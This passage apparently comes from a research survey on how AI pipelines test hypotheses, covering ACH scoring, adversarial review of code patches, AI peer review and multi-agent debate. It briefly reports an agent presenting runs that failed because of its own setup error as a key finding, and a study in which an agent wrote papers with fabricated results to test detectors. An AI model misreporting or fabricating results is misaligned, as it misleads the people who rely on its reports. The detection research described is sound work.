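The weight *d*ⱼ is the variance of the indicator's ratings across the hypotheses. An indicator that fits every hypothesis equally well has a weight of zero, which automates Heuer's instruction to delete evidence that does not distinguish between the hypotheses. Unlike Heuer's count, the formula also counts supporting evidence. The system outputs the hypothesis with the highest score. In an optional version, one agent argues for each hypothesis and a judge makes the final choice, regardless of the scores.

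Suppose two countries are in a border dispute and the question is whether their forces will clash within two weeks. The table uses three indicators and three articles to keep the arithmetic short. The numbers are illustrative, and the five possible ratings are spaced evenly from −1 to 1.

| Indicator | Rating for "clash" | Rating for "no clash" | Weight | Total match in the articles | Added to "clash" | Added to "no clash" |
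|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops move to the border | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| The governments schedule talks | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.8 | −0.225 | 0.225 |
| Officials criticise each other | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | | | **0.375** | **−0.375** |

EMR-ACH would output "clash". If every indicator had a weight of 1, it would output "no clash", because the articles contain much more about the talks than about the troops.

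With two hypotheses, the variance used as the weight is a quarter of the squared gap between the two ratings. The formula multiplies this weight by the ratings, so an indicator's influence on the choice grows with the cube of the gap. The gap is 2 for the troops and 1 for the talks, so the troops count eight times as much for the same degree of match. This weighting is much steeper than Heuer's doubled marks, but the cube doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, and one mistaken pair of extreme ratings can outweigh seven correct but milder pairs.

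Other weaknesses of ACH remain. If four more outlets carry the announcement of the talks and each is a full match, the total for that indicator rises to 5.8 and the answer changes to "no clash", although nothing new has happened. The draft does describe an optional step that merges duplicate facts. An indicator that no article shows adds nothing to either score, so an absence of troop movements could not count against a clash. Heuer told analysts to list such absences as evidence. The formula also has no term for how often disputes like this one lead to fighting.

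It is not yet known whether EMR-ACH works. The draft refers to code from April 2026, and its results tables contain only placeholders for the system. Aperstein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that structured reasoning beats free-form reasoning on three sets of questions. Their pilot on 79 prediction-market questions shows only that two simple prompts without a matrix did no better than always giving the most common answer, which is right about 83% of the time.

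They plan to judge the system mainly on questions where the outcome broke with the recent pattern, such as when a company that usually beats its earnings forecast misses it. This stops a system from scoring well by always predicting that the pattern will continue. But a system that always predicted a break would get all of these questions right, so the result will mean little without the separate score for questions where the pattern held.

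The draft also describes the human evidence too favourably. Aperstein and colleagues cite the 2019 experiment by Dhami, Belton and Mandel as finding that ACH reduces selection bias "when applied rigorously". That experiment found mixed results on bias, and most of the participants who used ACH did not apply it rigorously.

### Gains from prompting and gains from training

The most favourable results so far come from detective stories. In *Make LLMs See Like Investigators, Not Just Think More*, Lee, Kang and Shin (2026) tested their method, PRISM, with ten models of different sizes on murder mysteries from the MuSR benchmark. Each model read a long story and picked the culprit from a list of suspects. PRISM, which borrows techniques from criminal investigators and intelligence analysts, did better than general-purpose prompting strategies on all ten models.

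Lee and colleagues also ran an ablation, which means removing parts of a method to see which ones matter. The stage that organises the analysis around hypotheses produced 89% of the improvement, excluding the gain from filtering out irrelevant information. For example, if filtering raised accuracy from 60% to 65% and the full method raised it to 75%, that stage would account for 8.9 of the last 10 points. The 89% is a share of the gain, so it doesn't measure how large the gain was.

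Murder mysteries are unusually well suited to scoring rival hypotheses. Each story in the benchmark was generated from clues planned in advance, so the text contains enough evidence to identify one suspect. A research pipeline may have neither a complete list of hypotheses nor enough evidence to choose between them.

Results on exam questions are weaker. In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had several agents answer a multiple-choice question separately, then had a decision agent read their answers and choose one. The ACH prompt instructed the decision agent to treat the candidate answers as rival hypotheses, work through the ACH steps, and then challenge the leading answer. The five models tested were GPT-4 and four open models such as Llama 3 8B, all far behind current ones.

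Averaged over three benchmarks, a single agent got 65.9% of the questions right and the ACH version got 67.9%. A decision agent that also read the other agents' answers but had an ordinary prompt got 66.0%, so the ACH prompt seems to add about two points. On MMLU-Pro, the hardest benchmark, the ordinary prompt and the ACH prompt both averaged 48.0%. GPT-4, the strongest model, scored 69.0% there on its own, 71.2% with the ordinary prompt and 64.2% with the ACH prompt. A fixed procedure may hinder a model that already reasons well, but results from one old model are not enough to establish that.

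Training produced a much larger gain. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatic rewards, to turn a small Qwen model into a decision agent. In the first stage, the agent earned rewards for correct answers, the right format and following the ACH steps. In the second, a shorter version of the instructions gradually replaced the full one, and the agent could earn the reward without following the steps exactly. The trained agent averaged 77.5%, compared with 67.5% for a standard Qwen model of the same size given only the ACH prompt.

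The training also rewarded correct answers to questions of the same kind as the test, so this 10-point gain does not measure ACH's contribution. On MMLU-Pro, the trained agent got 61.8% right when reading answers from a model that was right only 32.5% of the time. It was probably working out many of the answers itself instead of just weighing the ones it received.

The ablation gives the percentage of correct answers for four versions:

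| Version of the decision agent | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.6 | 52.5 | 89.0 |
| First stage only (strict ACH) | 68.1 | 49.4 | 84.0 |
| Second stage only (looser ACH) | 71.5 | 52.1 | 89.7 |
| Both stages | 78.5 | 65.2 | 96.0 |

An agent trained only to follow ACH strictly did worse than one with a plain prompt on all three benchmarks, and the second stage alone made almost no difference. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the first stage teaches the reasoning and the second teaches the agent to use it flexibly. That may be right, but none of the four versions went through both stages with a different reasoning procedure, so the ablation can't show that competing hypotheses were what helped.

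### Where the hypotheses come from

Exam questions and murder mysteries include the right answer among the options, but a research pipeline has to generate its own explanations, and no scoring rule can choose one that is missing. An omission also distorts confidence in the explanations that remain. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a drug has no effect, a 36% chance that it works through mechanism A and a 24% chance that it works through mechanism B. A pipeline that lists only A and B, and makes their probabilities add up to 100%, will report 60% for A even if it scores the evidence perfectly.

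Language models seem more likely to leave out "no effect" than any other explanation. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each paper, they gave 26 models the background and the research puzzle without the authors' hypotheses, and asked for as many hypotheses as the authors had stated. They then counted the substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect is absent, and excluded the formal nulls that accompany every statistical test. Authors proposed a substantive null in 0.8% of papers, and nearly all the models proposed one in less than 0.4%. In 90.6% of the papers where the authors had proposed one, none of the models did.

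In one example, the human researchers predicted that changing the political mix of people's social media feeds for six months would not alter their feelings about the opposing party, because those feelings come from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that seeing more of the other side would make people warmer towards it. The reasoning model o3 predicted that the effect would depend on how partisan people already were. A matrix built from the two models' hypotheses would have left out the researchers' prediction.

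Bao and colleagues suspect that the cause is the scientific literature the models were trained on, since journals publish few null results. Training models to please users is another possible cause, but models without that training did not consistently propose more nulls. The comparison may favor the human authors, who could have seen preliminary results before they wrote their hypotheses. Still, the gap persisted when the models received the paper's full introduction or could search the web.

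The human rate of 0.8% is itself low, and it does not measure how often effects are absent. Developers can fix this omission by adding "no effect" to every list, along with "an error in the data or code", but they cannot add an explanation that nobody has thought of.

ACH and related techniques might help a model think of more explanations. *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 988 cases built from research papers, company filings, accident investigations and reports on computer failures, with the conclusions removed. Fifteen models proposed hypotheses, first directly and then with a menu of 12 structured techniques that included ACH. Another language model compared the resulting sets in pairs. With the techniques, Kimi K2.5's share of wins rose from 12% to 21%, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 72% to 57%. A model's initial strength did not predict whether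 it gained or lost.

The type of problem mattered more. When the ratings are averaged by field, the techniques did better for all 15 models in the three investigative fields (finance, computer failures and accidents) than in the three scientific ones, where 12 of the models got worse. One possible reason is that the techniques come from intelligence work, which resembles accident investigation more than it resembles biology. Another is that the scientific cases called for a single hypothesis, so a model that had thought of several had to discard all but one. Zhong and colleagues read some of the models' intermediate work and found a similar failure, which they call "candidate compression", in which models identified several plausible explanations but left some out of their final answers. A pipeline could avoid this by passing the full list of explanations to the scoring step.

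These ratings show which hypotheses the judges preferred, not which were true. Human experts ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judging model did, but neither could check which hypotheses were correct. On average, the judging model rated the hypotheses of three AI models higher than those drawn from the original documents, which reported finished investigations.

### Accuracy without calibration

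None of these results measures calibration. PRISM and AgentCDM improved accuracy, and EMR-ACH gives a single answer with no probability. We therefore don't know whether a hypothesis that wins by a wide margin is more likely to be true than one that barely wins.

To turn matrix scores into probabilities, developers would have to fit the conversion to past questions, as in Platt scaling, which could also supply the missing base rate. The softmax, a standard conversion formula, is not enough. It would convert the scores in the border example to a 68% chance of a clash, but would give 82% if the search had returned two copies of every article, even though the copies add no information. Aperstein and colleagues already have suitable data, including about 1,170 prediction-market questions with known outcomes and the crowd's probability for each. They could use these questions to test whether the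 margin between the top two hypotheses separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence does.

The closest existing evidence comes from Bao and colleagues, who asked paper authors and three AI models to rate how likely hypotheses were to be true, on a scale from 1 to 9. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the authors' ratings. Authors gave weak ideas low ratings, while the models rated almost everything slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely widened the spread. Because the authors could be wrong too, this comparison does not test calibration, but it is a reason to doubt a model's overall judgment of plausibility.

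A matrix may partly avoid this problem because the model answers narrower questions. Aperstein and colleagues argue that a model can judge whether an article mentions military exercises more reliably than it can predict a war. That is plausible for matching articles to indicators, but deciding how strongly an exercise implies war still requires the kind of judgement on which the models and the authors disagreed.

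The ratings may also depend on which answer the pipeline appears to favour. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 models and found that those most likely to reach the right conclusion under neutral conditions were often the most likely to change it under pressure towards a particular answer.

In a pipeline, the pressure could come from a draft that already favours one hypothesis. If a model filled in the matrix without seeing that draft, the draft would at least not directly influence its scores.

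## Agents told to find flaws in finished work

A disconfirming agent can review finished work, such as a computer program or a draft paper, and give a verdict without a list of rival explanations. The wording of the request may affect the verdict. Asking what is wrong with the work requires the agent to search for faults before estimating the chance that the work is correct. If the agent is asked whether the work is correct, it can collect signs that it is and stop once the work looks plausible.

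Kaddour and colleagues compared the two instructions in February 2026. They used software repairs because each one either passes its tests or fails, so they could score every estimate.

### One hundred repairs

The tasks were a random sample of 100 from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of problems in real software projects. Solutions to the benchmark's problems change 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all well behind current models, each attempted the tasks. Other agents running on the same model then estimated the probability of success. They could read the code and its history but not the test results.

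Some agents estimated the chance of success before the work began, knowing only the task and the existing code. Others watched the attempt and gave estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. A third group reviewed the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). When the prompt simply asked these reviewers how likely the patch was to be correct, they predicted average success rates of 73% for GPT, 77% for Gemini and 61% for Claude. The true rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

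Seeing the patch did not seem to help reviewers tell good patches from bad ones. Their AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude, compared with 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 for the agents that gave estimates before any code existed. All three differences point the same way, but none is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures reviewers. On one task for the web browser qutebrowser, the early agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the patch needed an exact setting name that the agent could not look up. The reviewer saw a tidy implementation and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

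*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same overconfidence with three ways of asking agents how confident they were. It attributes this to agents' tendency to justify actions they have committed to. But commitment can't be the whole explanation, because the reviewers in the software experiment had not written the patches.

### Asking for bugs

The adversarial reviewer received the same patch at the same stage, with a prompt to find problems such as edge cases and gaps. It had to explore the surrounding code and report any flaws it found before giving a probability.

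In one task, search results in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, were missing an identifier. The patch added one line that put the identifier on the list of fields to fetch from the database. The ordinary reviewer noted that the line matched how the catalogue handled similar identifiers and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further and found that a later function, which assembles the output, would still leave the identifier out. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

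The table compares ordinary and adversarial review across all 100 tasks. In cells with two numbers, the first is for ordinary review and the second is for adversarial review.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence | 73% → 61% | 77% → 62% | 61% → 47% |
| ECE | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.26 |
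| AUROC | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Fall in confidence, working patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in confidence, failed patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

Calibration improved for all three models, but all three stayed overconfident by at least 20 points. Ordinary reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, and adversarial reviewers did so for 45%. For all three models, the adversarial reviewers also had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who reads no code and always predicts the model's overall success rate. That forecaster would score 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

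A reviewer can also find a problem and then dismiss it. In another of the paper's examples, the adversarial reviewer raised some concerns, called them minor and gave a patch that failed an 85% chance of success. The ordinary reviewer had given it 92%.

### Lower confidence or better judgement

The last two rows of the table show whether confidence shifted uniformly or became better at distinguishing working patches from failed ones. GPT's confidence fell by almost the same amount on both, and its AUROC did not improve, so looking for bugs seems to have lowered its confidence whether or not the patch worked.

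Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling to the ordinary GPT reviewer's estimates, which reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for adversarial review. They take this as confirmation that the adversarial prompt added nothing that recalibration could not supply. The 0.01 is weak evidence by itself, since giving every patch an estimate of 35% would have produced an error of zero. The equal falls in confidence support their conclusion better.

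For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed patches than on working ones, as it should if the reviewers were finding real bugs. The OpenLibrary case shows how this can happen. But chance could easily have produced differences of this size (the p-values are 0.18 and 0.09), and only 22 of Gemini's patches worked, so a few unusual cases could have a large effect on its result.

The extra effort could also explain some of the gain. Adversarial reviewers took 23.4 steps on average and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for ordinary reviewers. An ordinary reviewer made to read for 23 steps might also have noticed the function that dropped the identifier. The experiment did not include such a reviewer, so it can't separate the effect of looking for bugs from the effect of looking longer.

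The same study also shows that simply lowering confidence can improve calibration, without any insight into the work. Taking the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the work cut its calibration error to 0.32, nearly as low as with adversarial review, though no agent had searched for bugs. Taking the higher estimate gave GPT the best AUROC of any method, 0.68, with a calibration error of 0.44.

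The other result concerns the agents that watched the work in progress. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and its calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.21. But its AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52, so if anything it got worse at telling which tasks would succeed. Its confidence dropped by 46 points on the tasks that succeeded and by only 38 on those that failed.

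Adversarial review also made the models less likely to agree on a wrong prediction. Before the work began, all three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Under adversarial review, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Per 100 tasks, wrong agreements fell from about 76 to 27, and right agreements rose from about 11 to 17.

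Kaddour and colleagues describe the drop in agreement as productive disagreement, but part of it may come from counting any estimate above 50% as a prediction of success. Gemini's estimates before the work averaged 99%, so when the models agreed at that stage, all three nearly always expected success. Adversarial review lowered the average estimates to between 47% and 62%, where small differences put the models on opposite sides of the cutoff. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would also have reduced agreement. The comparison is with estimates made before the work, so it doesn't show how much the adversarial prompt reduced agreement compared with ordinary review of finished patches.

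### Self-preference

A model reviewing work by a copy of itself may well be biased by self-preference, the tendency to rate its own output more highly than other work. Kaddour and colleagues tested for this on 25 tasks by having GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches. GPT rated its own patches higher, giving them 74% on average and Gemini's 51%. Gemini rated its own patches lower, giving them 72% and GPT's 91%.

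GPT's 23-point preference for its own patches is partly justified. Over the full 100 tasks, its patches worked 35% of the time and Gemini's 22%, so a perfectly informed judge would also have preferred GPT's by about 13 points. Gemini's preference for GPT's patches may be partly justified for the same reason. Both models were overconfident whichever patches they judged, so Kaddour and colleagues conclude that self-preference cannot explain their main result. GPT's calibration error was higher on Gemini's patches (0.44) than on its own (0.38). Changing the reviewer did not eliminate overconfidence in this small test, though a reviewer from another developer may still catch different errors.

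Much of the older research has the same problem. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) points out that most earlier studies used open-ended tasks such as conversation and summarising. These tasks have no right answer, so nobody could tell whether a judge that preferred its own work was biased or was a strong model correctly recognising that its work was better.

Any leniency matters because current models still produce faulty work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

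An earlier round of the tests produced a mistake that a lenient reviewer might let through. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and Astra presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The write-up matched the data, so a reviewer who checked only for that would have found no problem. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to point out that something other than ability could explain the missing answers.

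A model may also favour AI writing in general, not only its own, and using a reviewer from a different developer would not remove that bias. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, took precautions against both biases when they compared AI and human reviews of 124 academic papers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, and GPT-5.5, from another developer, judged them. King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to check whether the judge was responding to the prose, and asked former journal editors to judge a sample.

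### A sentence about an earlier revision

A reviewer's verdict can depend heavily on prompt details unrelated to the quality of the work. Torres (2026), in *No. 034* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes an experiment by Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim with four models and 200 published papers. Adding a sentence saying that the authors had already revised the manuscript once raised the acceptance rate from 4% to 18%. The rate for Gemini 3.7 Flash rose from 15.5% to 68.5%.

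Gemini 3.7 Flash accounts for nearly the whole increase. If each model reviewed every paper once with each prompt, the four models accepted about 32 of 800 submissions without the sentence and 144 with it. Gemini accounted for 31 of those 32 acceptances and 137 of the 144. The other three models accepted almost nothing with either prompt. The fourfold rise therefore does not show that AI reviewers in general respond this strongly, and a developer would have to test the particular model in use.

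Some increase may be reasonable, because a revised manuscript is more likely to be sound than a first draft. But the text was the same in both conditions, and 53 points is a large increase for a sentence that anyone could add. Le Guellec and Kim conclude more broadly that reviewers must be accountable for the experiments they request, and that a language model cannot be.

Research pipelines create the same situation whenever they revise a draft and send it back to the reviewer. If the reviewer can tell that it is reading a second version, it may be more likely to approve the draft even if the revision fixed nothing. Developers can check for this by resubmitting some drafts unchanged but labeled as revisions. Any rise in acceptance would then be due to the label.

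### Thresholds and detection in research papers

The revision experiment can't show whether the sentence changed the reviewers' ability to tell good papers from bad, because all 200 papers had been good enough for a journal. Testing that would require comparing how often reviewers object to sound papers with how often they object to unsound ones.

*BadScientist* (2025) had an AI agent write convincing papers with fabricated results, then tested whether other models could tell them from genuine ones. With the more cautious of two detection prompts, OpenAI's o3 flagged 81.6% of the fabricated papers and 44.9% of the genuine ones. With the other prompt, which asked only for detection, it flagged 98.0% and 84.0%.

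Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a way to compare the two prompts. Suppose a reviewer gives every paper a level of suspicion and flags those above a threshold. If the levels for fabricated and genuine papers follow two bell curves of equal width, the distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = z(\text{share of fabricated papers flagged}) - z(\text{share of genuine papers flagged})$$

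where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves *d*′ the same. For o3, *d*′ is 0.90 − (−0.13) = 1.03 with the cautious prompt and 2.05 − 0.99 = 1.06 with the detection-only prompt. The change of prompt therefore moved the threshold and left the model's ability to spot fabrication almost exactly where it was.

A different threshold can still be useful. If half the papers are fabricated, a paper that o3 passes under the cautious prompt has a 25% chance of being fabricated, compared with 11% under the detection-only prompt. However, the chance that a flagged paper is fabricated also falls, from 65% to 54%. A pipeline with the resources to re-examine most of its conclusions might accept that, but it should not treat the extra objections as evidence that the agent has become better at telling fabricated papers from genuine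 ones.

The other two models in the test, also from 2025, did worse. With the detection-only prompt, o4-mini flagged genuine papers more often than fabricated ones. When the models wrote ordinary reviews, they often raised concerns about integrity but recommended acceptance anyway. Adding an explicit integrity check sometimes increased acceptance.

Current models differ widely in how readily they recommend major revision or rejection. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the reviews, ranging from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. Some of these verdicts may have been right, since published articles can have serious faults, but those of the model at 100% don't help distinguish flawed articles from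 sound ones. When each article contained one planted flaw in its methods or statistics, the models found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

A prompt that tells the reviewer what to check may work better than one that only asks it to be more severe. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. The errors ranged from blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100, to subtle, such as a changed sign in a minor term of an equation. Three models reviewed the papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of detailed instructions. The table gives the percentage of errors they found in the astrophysics papers, first with the short prompt and then with the long one.

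| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical errors | 56 → 79 | 80 → 80 | 13 → 58 |
| Mathematical errors | 33 → 55 | 74 → 76 | 2 → 45 |
| Misreported citations | 9 → 21 | 22 → 18 | 4 → 11 |
| General errors | 49 → 58 | 67 → 73 | 27 → 36 |
| All errors | 37 → 53 | 61 → 61 | 12 → 37 |

The long prompt helped Claude and Gemini a lot, mostly by getting them to check numbers and equations. GPT-5.5 already found most of the errors in numbers and equations with the short prompt, and gained almost nothing overall. On clean copies of the papers, most of the 12 reviewing systems in the study had false-positive rates below 10%, although the rates varied with the prompt. A lower threshold for reporting errors may therefore explain some of the gain, but probably not most of it. This fits the death-penalty experiment, in which asking people a specific question helped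 them more than asking them to be fair.

The long prompt added only 6 to 9 points for general errors, well within the margins of error. This category is the closest to a faulty research conclusion, and it includes results that don't fit the methods, abstracts that contradict the paper, and typos. Language models planted all the errors, each by editing a particular place in the text. A mistaken conclusion such as Astra's, where the text is consistent but the inference is wrong, is probably harder to find.

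Giving a reviewer more material does not always help either. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that models gave slightly higher review scores and detected fewer errors when they received a paper's figures along with its text. The models also described figures they had not been given. As with the software patches, more complete work seems to have reassured the reviewer.

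The most favourable evidence is about the content of AI reviews, not their verdicts. In King and Worthington's comparison, the AI reviews beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure and contained about a third as many incorrect claims. The AI reviewer was instructed to make constructive suggestions throughout the paper and was not told to look for a fatal flaw. King and Worthington did not test whether the reviews' verdicts separated sound papers from unsound ones, or whether acting on the reviews improved the papers. A pipeline may therefore benefit more from investigating an AI reviewer's individual objections than from adjusting confidence in the work to match the reviewer's overall verdict.

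Nobody seems to have repeated the shift analysis on research conclusions. Zubeldia and colleagues counted the errors that reviewers found, and Hamroun counted recommendations, but neither count gives the probability that a paper's conclusion is true. A researcher could use their doctored papers to test this, asking for that probability on the clean and doctored copies of each paper with both an ordinary prompt and an adversarial one. The test is whether the adversarial prompt lowers confidence more on the doctored copies. The planted flaws would have to be serious enough to overturn the conclusion, because finding a typo gives a reviewer no reason to change its estimate.

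## Debate between agents and panels of AI reviewers

A pipeline can use several agents instead of one to evaluate a conclusion. In a debate, the agents read each other's arguments and can change their answers. In a panel, each agent writes a separate review, and the system combines the reviews. Both methods depend on the agents making different mistakes.

### How a debate works

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form of debate. Each agent first answers the question separately. In each later round, every agent reads all the answers from the previous round and keeps or revises its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the final answer. Some systems end with a judge instead. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) tests a design in which a Constructor argues for a position, an Auditor looks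 for errors and gaps in the argument, and a Synthesizer reads both and gives the answer.

Exchanging answers does not by itself make a group more accurate. Zhu and colleagues start from a 2025 proof by Choi and colleagues, who treat an agent's belief as a tally of answers. Suppose an agent's tally is three for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads an answer from a copy with the same tally. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the agent's tally becomes four to two, or 67%. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the tally becomes three to three, or 50%. The agent's average accuracy after the exchange is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 50% = 60%, the same as before.

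Stated confidence helps a debate only when it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Suppose the agent counts a confident answer twice. The average rises to 63% if the copy is confident only when it is right, but is again 60% if the copy is always confident.

### Opponents who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models. After each round, each debater privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening round to 83.3% after the last.

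One side wins each debate and the other loses, so half of all debaters win, however good the models or the judge. If debaters are calibrated, their average confidence must therefore be 50%. The average for these debaters was 23 percentage points too high at the start and 33 too high at the end. Two calibrated opponents could both say 75% in a single debate, because each may know something the other doesn't, but lower confidence in other debates would have to offset this. Both sides gave themselves at least 75% in 61.7% of the debates. To bring the average down to 50%, debaters in the rest would have had to average less than 10%.

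Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves, in case a model's confidence had risen because it thought its opponent was weaker. Confidence still rose, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the debaters began at 50.0% and ended at 57.1%. Confidence also rose when each side could see the other's confidence rating. Prompting the models to consider why their opponent might win slowed the rise, much as considering the opposite helped people in the experiments on human judgement.

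These ratings measure how confident a debater is of winning, and a debater can expect to win with a case it considers false. Competition may also have contributed to the high confidence. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) found that models became excessively competitive in debates where only one side could win, and often admitted it afterwards. The verdicts of Prasad and Nguyen's AI jury were also unreliable, so we don't know whether confidence rose more for the better arguments, only that the average was far too high.

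The ten models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current ones. The closest experiments from 2026 use cooperative debates, in which agents try to find the right answer together. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) put ten copies of a small model through three rounds of debate on hard mathematics and knowledge questions, and compared them with copies that corrected their own answers alone. Debate narrowed the gap between the agents' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones, but that gap was already small, because the three models in the study gave the maximum confidence rating of 100 between 78.5% and 95.6% of the time. In the worst case, agents running on the model Ministral reported 98.1% confidence and got 14.4% of the answers right.

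Debate does not always weaken discrimination. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), the AUROC of the agents' confidence rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second. But second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence and only 0.10 with correctness, so an agent's confidence after a debate may just reflect how confident it was at the start. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for answers given with 60% to 70% confidence.

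### When debate improves the answers

Zhu and colleagues tried to give debates varied starting answers and informative confidence, both of which the tally model lacks. For variety, they sampled ten answers and chose five, including as many different answers as possible. For confidence, they used reinforcement learning to reward agents for confidence that matched their accuracy and for making good use of each other's confidence. The table shows their results averaged over six question-answering benchmarks.

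| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote among five agents, no debate | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied answers, training without the confidence reward | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Varied answers, training with the confidence reward | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Ordinary debate did worse than a simple vote for both models, and for Qwen it did worse than a single agent. The full method beat the vote by about two points. The last two rows both involve training, and comparing them suggests that the confidence reward added two points for Qwen and one for Llama. The gain is modest, the models are small, and the training used questions from four of the six benchmarks.

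Starting debates from varied answers raised the share of questions where at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. But choosing for variety discards information about how often each answer came up, and an answer that seven of ten samples agree on is more likely to be right than one that appears once. On the broad knowledge test MMLU, debates from varied answers scored about two points below a plain vote. This is a reason for a research pipeline to generate many explanations but record how often each one came up.

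A debate that starts with most agents holding the wrong answer seldom recovers. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), groups that began this way ended unanimous on the same wrong answer 76% of the time, for both Qwen and Llama. When the agents reconsidered their answers without communicating, this happened 54% of the time for Qwen and 43% for Llama. Most debating groups stopped changing their answers after a single turn. A developer who treats the final unanimity as strong evidence would be misled in these cases. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) tested debates on logic puzzles and found that success depended mainly on the models' ability, more than on the debate format.

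Weighting agents by confidence may also work less well for critics than for authors. Keramati and colleagues measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each piece of text as it wrote. GPT-4o-mini played both the Constructor and the Auditor in debates about how to grade student essays, and GPT-5-mini scored the quality of their reasoning. Confidence correlated with that score at an average of 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. It also identified serious failures, such as invented evidence, better for the Constructor (AUROC 0.804) than for the Auditor (0.634).

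Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and reported the strongest correlations, so both figures are probably too high. They tested one old model on one task, and GPT-5-mini's scores may be wrong. But if the difference holds up, a pipeline that settles disputes by internal confidence would judge its disconfirming agent's arguments less reliably than the arguments that agent attacks.

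### The effective number of reviewers

Reviewers who never communicate can still repeat one another's mistakes. Suppose each of *n* reviewers gives a score that differs from the correct one by a random error of variance σ², and any two reviewers' errors have correlation *r*. The variance of their average score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)}{n}$$

With independent reviewers it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers whose average would be just as precise:

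$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

Eight reviewers with a correlation *r* of 0.3 count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent reviewers. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many reviewers a developer adds.

| Correlation between errors | 3 reviewers | 8 reviewers | 20 reviewers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
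| 0.66 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

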